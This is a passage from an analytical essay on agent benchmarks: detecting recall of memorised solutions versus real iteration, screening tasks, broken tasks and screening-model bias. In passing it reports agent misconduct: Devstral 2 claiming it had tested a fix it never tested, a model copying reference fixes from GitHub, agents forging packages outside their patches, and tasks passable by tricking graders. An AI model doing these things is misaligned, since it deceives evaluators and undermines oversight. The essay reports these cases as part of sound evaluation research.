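The record is much weaker evidence about the starting point. A reader could look for the published masses in GPT-5.5's first program. If the masses appeared there before the agent had fitted anything to the data, the agent had probably recalled them.

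### Where the whale design came from

Malena's whale run is harder to classify. In its first snapshot, the agent, using GLM 5.2, already planned to match photographs by their embeddings, and after the 17th of 80 snapshots it only refined the design. But Brilliantov and colleagues save snapshots just before long jobs and submissions, so the agent may have examined the data before the first snapshot.

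The task comes from a 2018 Kaggle competition, and people have published many solutions to it and similar problems. The blog post *One-Shot Learning on Humpback Whales with Siamese Nerual Networks* (2018) builds on a public notebook by Martin Piotte, which used a network that compares pairs of photographs. *Humpback Whale Identification Challenge* (Simões and Meidanis, 2021) describes the top three solutions, all public, from a follow-up competition that Kaggle ran a year after the first. The second- and third-placed solutions used ArcFace, a training method that pushes the embeddings of different individuals apart. The third-placed solution then identified each whale by the angle between embeddings.

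The closest match is from a later contest, a 2022 competition on whales and dolphins. Slides from Rist, a company whose team came second, describe a basic approach with the same steps as Malena's, in the same order: train with ArcFace, compute embeddings, find the five closest individuals, then insert "new individual" where appropriate.

GLM 5.2 therefore very likely learned the recipe before the run began, but the match doesn't show from which source. The task suggests some of the steps, since it includes a "new whale" label. Comparing photographs is also a natural choice when there are few of each animal. In the follow-up competition, 41 per cent of the whales had only one labelled photograph.

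To connect the run to a particular solution, a reader would look for choices that the task doesn't suggest. For example, all three top teams in the follow-up competition mirrored their photographs and treated the mirrored tails as extra whales. Brilliantov and colleagues don't mention this trick in their short account of the run. They do say that Malena tried the image networks EfficientNetV2, ConvNeXt and Swin, which are all newer than the 2018 and 2019 solutions, so the agent had at least updated the choice of networks.

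The refinement after that looks real. Around the fifteenth snapshot, the agent had a score of 0.663 and had worked out that perfect detection of new whales would raise it to 0.722. It considered building a better detector but chose to improve the embeddings first. This could be read as ignoring its own diagnosis, or as a sensible choice, since perfect detection would add only 0.059 and better embeddings could help with the remaining 0.278. The final design also replaced the simple threshold in the first plan with a small trained classifier that uses how far the best match stands out from the others.

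The most plausible explanation is therefore that the agent recalled a recipe and then did real tuning, although the published excerpts cover only a few of the 80 snapshots.

Even when an agent reads its results carefully, it may learn little from them. In another competition, on tweet sentiment, Malena trained a model on a second round of pseudo-labels and increased the passes over the data from three to four. The model's validation score rose from 0.7199 to 0.7212. The agent checked the change on each of five splits of the data, found that one had got worse, and submitted the new version. Because it had changed two things at once, it couldn't tell which had helped. The gain was also so small that it could have been noise.

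### First attempts and best attempts

Researchers can also summarise many trajectories by counting how often an agent beats its first attempt. *RSIBench-Data* paired four agents with six benchmarks. In each pairing, the agent repeatedly designed training data for another model and saw how the trained model scored. The agents beat their first valid attempt in 14 of the 24 pairings (58 per cent).

Ignoring ties, 58 per cent is no more than luck would produce in searches of three or more attempts. If an agent made three equally good, independent attempts, the first would be the best only a third of the time, so 67 per cent of such searches would show an improvement. With five attempts, 80 per cent would. The agents' first ideas may often have been better than their later ones, perhaps because the agents started with a standard recipe and had nothing as good to try next.

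The researchers instead emphasise that, of the 23 searches that continued after reaching their best score, 18 ended with a lower-scoring attempt and the other five only matched the best. They conclude that agents don't consistently turn feedback into improvements. That may be true, but these figures are poor evidence for it, because a search can't end above its own best score, however much the agent learned.

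At most one of the 24 searches ended on a new best, which is more informative because an agent that improved steadily would often end on one. But a sensible agent may also stop only after several attempts have failed to help. The agents could choose any of their trained models as the final model, so a poor last attempt wasted some of the budget without necessarily lowering the result.

The researchers also read the trajectories and found that in the stronger runs, the agent formed accurate hypotheses, validated its training examples, used data that matched the behaviour the model needed, and kept the best model so far. These findings are plausible, but a reader who knows the scores can easily find good reasoning in the successful runs. For example, a hypothesis may look accurate only because the next score went up.

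Tasks from ordinary work are less likely than benchmark tasks to have a published solution. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a set of tasks that Epoch AI took from its own work, including graphic design and planning research projects. Epoch grades models by the standards it expects of human work. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 per cent on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard for employees.

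These scores don't show how often the models revised their work. But if a model made few revisions on such a task, recall would be an unlikely reason, since the model would probably have no solution to recall. It might instead have overrated its first draft. Few revisions are therefore weak evidence of recall.

### Answers that agents looked up

Reviews of large collections of logs, including CAISI's, have found agents that got answers from outside the intended task, for example from web pages or files in the test environment. These cases are comparatively easy to find because the agent has to open the page or file. A program can search thousands of logs for that action, and a person can then read the suspicious ones.

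An agent can recall a solution from training without looking anything up, so a log with no lookups doesn't rule out recall. But a reader should check for lookups before treating an unexplained detail as recall. If the bat agent uses the winner's 15-kilohertz filter, the number may have come from a web page it opened an hour earlier. The reader needs the full text of what each tool returned, since a summary of the run could easily leave out the line containing the answer.

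### How far to trust a reading

An agent's explanation of its actions may be wrong. Devstral 2 said that it had thoroughly tested a fix when it had run no tests. A less obvious problem affects a measure in *CONTEXTBENCH* that required each agent, before submitting, to list the code it had used for its patch. The lists left out between 18 per cent (GPT-5) and 44 per cent (Devstral 2) of the relevant code that the agents had opened. *CONTEXTBENCH* concludes that agents often find the right code and then fail to use it, but an agent could also have used the code and left it off the list.

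An evaluator can test a stated reason by restarting the run from that point with a different result. In the whale run, the evaluator could tell the agent that perfect detection of new whales would raise its score to 0.95 instead of 0.722. If several restarted copies switched to the detector, the comparison of scores probably guided the decision. If they all still worked on the embeddings, the stated reason probably had little to do with the agent's choice.

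Readers may also disagree, and simple percentages can hide this. Suppose two readers each flag 10 of 100 runs as recall, but only five runs are on both lists. They agree on 90 runs, mostly because they both left 85 unflagged. A common measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each reader flagged a tenth of the runs at random. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The value here is 0.44, so a second reader needs to check any one reader's claim that a particular run shows recall.

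A model can read far more runs than a person can, but if it reads its own runs, it may repeat the mistakes it made in them. Brilliantov and colleagues used GLM 5.2 to label the techniques in Malena's runs, many of which GLM 5.2 had produced.

Published examples also can't show how common a behaviour is. The gravitational-wave example is a single run on one of 134 tasks, and the researchers chose it as a case study. *CONTEXTBENCH* describes Devstral 2's odd behaviour as occasional in one place and frequent in another, and gives no count.

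To estimate how often an agent recalls particular solutions, an evaluator could draw runs at random and mix in runs on tasks too new for the model to have memorised, without telling the readers which are which. Suppose the readers flagged 30 of 100 runs on old tasks and 12 of 100 on new ones. The 12 would be false alarms, caused by good guesses and familiar recipes. If the two sets of tasks were otherwise similar, recall of particular solutions would account for the difference of 18 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11.

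## How benchmark designers require iteration, and what the rule costs

Designers can guard against recall before anybody runs an agent by choosing carefully which tasks to admit. A strict iteration requirement would exclude any task that some model solved without iteration. None of the admission rules described here is that strict. Most require something easier to check, such as an unpublished solution or a low success rate, and a task that needs no iteration can often meet these requirements.

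### What designers ask for

METR's *Bounty*, a call for agent tasks last updated in March 2024, asks for tasks that have no published solution, are unlikely to get one, and are not especially close to anything in the training data. If current models don't seem to have memorised a task, METR considers that a good sign but not completely reassuring. METR offered three times the cost of having a person do the task, so a task that took ten hours at $100 an hour would earn $3,000, or up to $4,500 with a bonus for other desirable features. A task with a solution online would probably get no bonus. METR also hoped to test whether agents can correct errors and keep making progress from feedback, but it didn't ask contributors to prove that feedback was necessary. The bounty is now on hold, according to METR's *Task Development Guide*.

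*EdgeBench* comes closest to requiring iteration. Its designers looked for tasks on which no current agent could reach the maximum score, with a workflow that supports continuous learning "rather than one-shot completion". They wanted long tasks because, in their view, agents usually solve short ones from memory. That is probably too sweeping, since GPT-5.4 passed most of García-Carrasco and colleagues' short controller tasks with a single submission, and that looked more like competence than recall. The criteria also don't ensure that iteration matters much to the score. If no agent can reach the maximum in 12 hours, none can reach it in one shot, but a first attempt could still earn nearly all the points the agent will ever get.

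*AutoSciBench* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that writes scientific data-analysis tasks, has an agent attempt them several times, and revises any that turn out too easy or unclear. It particularly looks for tasks that an agent can solve from a single tool output. In one example, the agent has to work out how many original molecules were in a sample, where each molecule carries a short DNA barcode. In the first version, it could count the distinct barcodes. The revised version includes sequencing errors, so one molecule can appear under several slightly different barcodes, and in all three trials the agent counted the errors as extra molecules. The revised task is better, but it doesn't strictly require iteration, because an agent that inspected the barcodes carefully before answering could get it right the first time.

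Designers of memory benchmarks have a similar problem, because an agent may solve a task without using the memory that the task is supposed to test. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) uses two or three experts to judge whether a system with memory would do better on each task than one without. *DolphinBench* (Rathi, Yadav and Singh, 2026) tests this experimentally, admitting a task only if GPT-5.6-Luna completes it in two runs with the earlier messages it depends on and fails in two runs without them. In one task, a simulated chief executive mentions going to the café Blue Bottle when out early, and later asks the agent to order a latte but doesn't name a café.

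The same design would work for iteration, by withholding feedback instead of the messages. But requiring only two failures is a weak test. An agent that picks the right café by luck a third of the time would still fail both runs without the messages 44 per cent of the time.

*AgentRewind* (2026) describes MettleBench, a set of 82 long tasks with three automatic checks. The reference solution has to pass, the untouched workspace has to fail, and a run that breaks the required order of steps has to fail at the step whose precondition it removed. The last check shows that the order matters, but an agent that knows the order could still finish on its first try. After a failed submission, the agent is told only the first checklist item it got wrong. An agent whose submission has four faults may therefore need four rounds to find out about them all, which would produce a large iteration gain without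 much learning.

Other designers select for difficulty. The call for tasks for version 3 of Terminal-Bench, a community benchmark of command-line work, specifies tasks "well beyond the current frontier of model ability". Terminal-Bench's *Harbor-Index*, which collects hard tasks from other benchmarks, keeps a task if at most 6 of 18 attempts succeed, with three models each making three attempts in each of two harnesses. This rule cut the pool from 6,627 tasks to 1,311, and later audits cut it to 82. The 18 attempts are all full agent runs, so the rule doesn't measure what iteration adds. A task that agents solve a quarter of the time, with or without feedback, would usually qualify.

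### Screening a pool of tasks

To enforce an iteration requirement, a designer would first have to define a one-shot attempt. *ALE-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of algorithm-design problems, has a "one-shot" setting in which a model can write up to five programs, with feedback between them. The designers allowed this because a failed first response could make a model look worse than it is. A screen that used this definition would reject tasks that need only a few rounds of feedback, and the designer may want those tasks. It is safer to let the model resend a badly formatted answer but show it no test results.

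Designers then decide how many trials to run. A task that a model solves in one shot 10 per cent of the time has a 59 per cent chance ($0.9^5$) of going unsolved in five trials and being kept. The table gives this chance for other success rates.

| True one-shot success rate | 5 trials | 10 trials | 30 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 74% |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 21% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 4% |
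| 20% | 33% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Adding models is no substitute for running more trials of each. Suppose three models get five trials each. If one has partly memorised the solution and has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding on each trial, while the other two never succeed, the task still has a 59 per cent chance of surviving.

The strict rule also becomes harder to satisfy as the designer runs more trials. A task with a one-shot success rate of 1 per cent would probably fail a screen of 150 trials, because there is a 78 per cent chance that at least one trial would succeed. A designer could avoid this problem by setting a threshold, such as requiring evidence that each model's one-shot success rate is below 10 per cent. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence takes 29 failures in a row.

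*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a study of small coding agents, gives an example of this with real tasks. Its baseline agent failed 83 of 128 tasks in all eight of its runs. Two modified versions of the agent then made eight attempts at each of the 83 and solved seven of them at least once. The researchers don't attribute these successes to the modifications, because an agent that solves a task one time in ten will still fail it in all eight runs 43 per cent of the time.

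An invented pool of 200 candidates illustrates the rest of the procedure. In one shot, the screening model has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 candidates and a 10% chance of solving each of another 40. It can solve 40 more only with feedback. The last 20 are broken, meaning that a fault in the tests or the description makes a correct solution fail. The table gives the expected number of candidates left after each step.

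| | Candidates | After five one-shot trials | After eight restarts | After a person attempts each task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved at once half the time | 100 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Solved at once a tenth of the time | 40 | 24 | 10 | 10 |
| Needs feedback | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Broken | 20 | 20 | 20 | 4 |
| **Broken share** | 10% | 23% | 29% | 7% |

The eight restarts, each a one-shot attempt, remove more of the easy tasks and set the score that the loop has to beat. That score is 57 per cent on a task with a 10 per cent one-shot success rate.

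Neither step removes broken tasks, so their share of the pool rises. The designer then needs to have someone who hasn't seen the reference solution solve each task from its description. The last column assumes that this exposes 16 of the 20 broken tasks. Running the reference solution takes less work and is worth doing first, but it can pass even when the description omits something the tests require. If the full agent solves a task without cheating, that is also evidence that the task works, but a designer who wants tasks beyond current models can't require the agent to solve them.

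None of these steps would remove a task whose solution the model partly remembers and then repairs with feedback. If 10 of the 40 tasks that need feedback closely resemble published ones, all 10 stay in the pool. The designer therefore also has to search for near-duplicates by meaning as well as wording, because string matching missed nearly all of the semantic duplicates that Spiesberger and colleagues found.

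Finally, the designer should measure the one-shot score again with new runs. Every surviving task scored zero in the screening trials, because the screen removed the others. Using that zero as the baseline would overstate the gain from iteration. In the invented pool, the 10 remaining tasks with a 10 per cent success rate would look as if they needed iteration every time. The designer has to repeat the one-shot trials whenever a new model comes out.

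### Broken tasks pass the screen

An iteration requirement selects tasks that models fail, so it favours broken tasks, which models fail very reliably. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently over 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of these tasks, despite earlier human screening.

In 35.5 per cent of the audited tasks, the tests required particular implementation details and rejected other correct solutions. For example, one task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, but its tests import a function called get_annotation that isn't in the description. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. One such description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, while the tests cover three. A further 5.1 per cent of tasks had other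 problems.

The 59.4 per cent figure doesn't directly estimate how many broken tasks a one-shot screen would admit, because o3 worked as an agent and solved some of the 138 tasks some of the time. But similar audits also found many broken tasks. Terminal-Bench's reviewers rejected as broken about a third of the hardest candidates for *Harbor-Index*. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) examined 125 tasks from the development of Terminal-Bench 3 that no agent had solved honestly. In 14 the reference solution failed, in 8 the infrastructure caused at least half of the failures, and 4 could be passed only by tricking the grader. For another 21, there wasn't enough evidence to say whether a solution existed.

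That left 78 tasks, only 25 of which had a reference solution that had passed more than once. Reviewers could not have found the faults from success rates alone. Among the submissions they rejected, agents solved ambiguous tasks 17 per cent of the time on average and broken or unstable ones 18 per cent, and they might solve a sound but difficult task about as often.

Requiring iteration doesn't fully solve the problem, because feedback can supply information that a bad description left out. In the type-hint task, a one-shot attempt would almost certainly fail unless the model guessed or remembered the name get_annotation. SWE-bench hides the test results, but suppose a harness returned the import error. The agent would read the missing name, rename its function and pass. The task would seem to be an ideal test of iteration, with a one-shot score near zero and a high score with feedback, but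 the agent would have learned only a name that the description should have included. MettleBench doesn't allow tasks like this, which require a value that the agent can only guess.

The usual reply is that designers should repair tasks before screening them. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* provides good evidence that this can work. After engineers edited a task's instructions, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch tried to solve it from the new text. The edit went ahead only if that solution passed the hidden tests. In one group of 27 tasks with repaired instructions, every system tested on the old versions had failed 18, and all the frontier systems now solve 15. Those tasks had looked hard mainly because their instructions were bad. An iteration requirement would have kept them if applied before the repair, but might have rejected many if applied afterwards.

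### What the repairs to SWE-bench Pro left open

In July 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken. The October revision affected many more. Of the 731 tasks, the designers repaired 391 and discarded 89, for the total of 480 mentioned earlier. For 223 of the repaired tasks, the only specific change was to the grading files. In another 141 tasks, 119 repaired and 22 discarded, the tests had required something that the instructions didn't state. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours reviewing the tasks that two audits had flagged.

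Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4 per cent of the 642 remaining tasks, all but four. The weakest of the 11 systems tested solves 87.2 per cent. The designers also selected 51 harder tasks, on which scores range from 52.9 to 98.0 per cent. The harder tasks are still useful for comparing weaker systems, but they leave little room for improvement at the top.

To keep agents from looking up the fix, the new protocol removes it from the repository's history and lets an agent connect only to the server that runs its model. In an earlier check with open network access, one frontier model copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. It solved only 237 of those tasks when GitHub was blocked. After the run, the harness grades the patch in a fresh copy of the environment, because some agents had forged software packages outside their patches.

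The model seems to have needed the copy on roughly a third of the 351 tasks. It didn't need it on the other 237, but blocking the network can't show whether it worked out those fixes or remembered them from training.

### The screening model gets the worst of it

A screen removes tasks that the screening model happened to solve and keeps the ones it happened to fail, which puts that model at a disadvantage when it later takes the test. The effect is quite clear in the results for *AutoSciBench*, which Kim, Lee and colleagues made in two versions. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote and screened the tasks for one, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so for the other. The table gives average accuracy over three scientific fields.

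| | Tasks made by Opus 4.8 | Tasks made by GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.3% | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 77.5% | 78.9% |
| Four other Claude models | 61.9% | 65.9% |
| Four other GPT models | 68.7% | 82.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol leads by 15.2 points on the tasks that Opus 4.8 made, and Opus 4.8 leads by 3.4 points on the tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol made. With about 150 tasks in each version, the 3.4-point lead could be due to chance, but the 15.2-point lead probably isn't. Anyone who saw only one version could easily misjudge how the two models compare.

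In the table, screening doesn't seem to hurt the screening model's relatives more than unrelated models, even though related models presumably make similar mistakes. The tasks made by Opus 4.8 are harder in general, but the other Claude models lose only 4.0 points on them, compared with 13.6 for the other GPT models. The penalty seems to fall on the particular model that screened the tasks, while its relatives may even benefit, perhaps because its way of writing tasks is familiar to them. This is only one study with four relatives on each side, and the same model wrote and screened the tasks, so the effects of writing and screening are hard to separate.

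Screening with several models, as *Harbor-Index* does, spreads the penalty but doesn't remove it. Its published results compare Gemini 3.1, which was used in the screening, with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, which are newer than the versions used. Gemini solved 12.2 per cent of the tasks in its own harness and GPT-5.5 solved 24.7 per cent. Some of that gap may come from the screening. A designer could avoid this by screening with models that won't appear in the results, or by reporting each model's score on tasks it wasn't used to screen.

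### Expiry

As agents improve, a task that needs iteration today may not need it next year. Kim, Lee and colleagues report that Opus 5 scored 19.5 points higher than Opus 4.8 on the tasks Opus 4.8 had made, and GPT-6 Astra scored 15.1 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on the tasks GPT-5.6 Sol had made. They take this as a sign of how quickly a fixed benchmark can get less challenging for better agents.

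Most of those gains probably came from replacing a model that the selection had penalised. If the newer models' advantage came mainly from greater ability, it should have been about as large on the version that the older model had not made. On that version, Opus 5 was only 6.6 points ahead of Opus 4.8, and GPT-6 Astra only 3.3 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. A screen can therefore become much less effective as soon as a different model takes the test, even if that model is no better.

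Real progress matters too. Bercovich (2026), a reviewer for Terminal-Bench, writes in the guideline *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* that many tasks that seemed reasonable for the second version would now be too easy. Terminal-Bench reports that Claude Fable 5 solved 83.8 per cent of version 2.1 but 33.8 per cent of version 3.0. It plans to keep releasing versions with repaired and added tasks.

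Regular updates could answer this objection, but they make scores harder to compare from year to year. If a designer removes every task that a new model solves in one shot, next year's scores will come from a harder set, and an agent that has improved may get a lower score. Keeping the retired tasks as a separate set would preserve the comparison. It would also let the designer investigate whether the new model solves them because it is more capable or because it trained on the published solutions.

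### Solving by thought alone

Bercovich thinks a good task fits in two paragraphs, may have quite a short solution, and is difficult because of the problem itself. It should make the agent think first, so one question to ask is whether the agent can reason about the problem "before diving into execution". A strict iteration requirement would select almost the opposite kind of task, because a model that reasoned perfectly beforehand could write the solution at once, and the rule would then exclude the task.

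METR's preferences fit the rule better. It wanted much of the difficulty in many tasks to come from ordinary nuisances, such as a faulty Python installation, messy data or unhelpful search results. A model can't fix a faulty installation by reasoning alone, because it first has to see what is wrong. But an agent could be very good at handling these nuisances and still be unable to solve a hard conceptual problem.

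A designer can partly answer the objection by withholding a fact that a one-shot attempt would need. In the bat competition, the organisers could slow a random tenth of the recordings to half speed without saying which. Even a stronger model would have to examine the recordings, so the task would stay useful for longer, though one careful look might be enough to solve it.

As a related check, Bercovich suggests that the reference solution should run commands that reveal the problem before it fixes anything. If it goes straight to the answer, its author may have relied on knowledge that the agent cannot get. This check guards against unfair tasks without penalising agents that solve fair ones quickly.

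The simplest remedy is to label tasks instead of deleting them. A benchmark could record each task's one-shot success rate and report separate scores for tasks that models can and cannot solve without feedback.

### Remembered skills in a risk assessment

Rejecting tasks that a model solves at once can be a serious mistake when assessing how dangerous the model is. Suppose a model attempts 40 hacking tasks. It solves 15 in one shot because it remembers the attacks, solves another 5 after working with feedback, and fails the other 20, so it scores 50 per cent. An iteration requirement removes the first 15 tasks, and the score falls to 5 out of 25, or 20 per cent. The model is just as dangerous as before, and the removed tasks are the ones it does fastest and most reliably.

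METR designed its bounty for this kind of assessment. It wanted a fairly even spread of difficulty, so that success on most tasks would suggest a serious risk and very little progress on any of them would suggest a low one. Removing the easy tasks would make low scores much less reassuring. METR also opposed artificial restrictions, since a real agent could use the internet and run code.

METR still wanted tasks that no model had memorised. The two aims are compatible if the assessor wants to know what the model could do in situations nobody has prepared it for. An assessor needs both familiar and new tasks and should report the results separately, because a single average could hide the fact that a model is dangerous only with known methods, or that it can find new ones.
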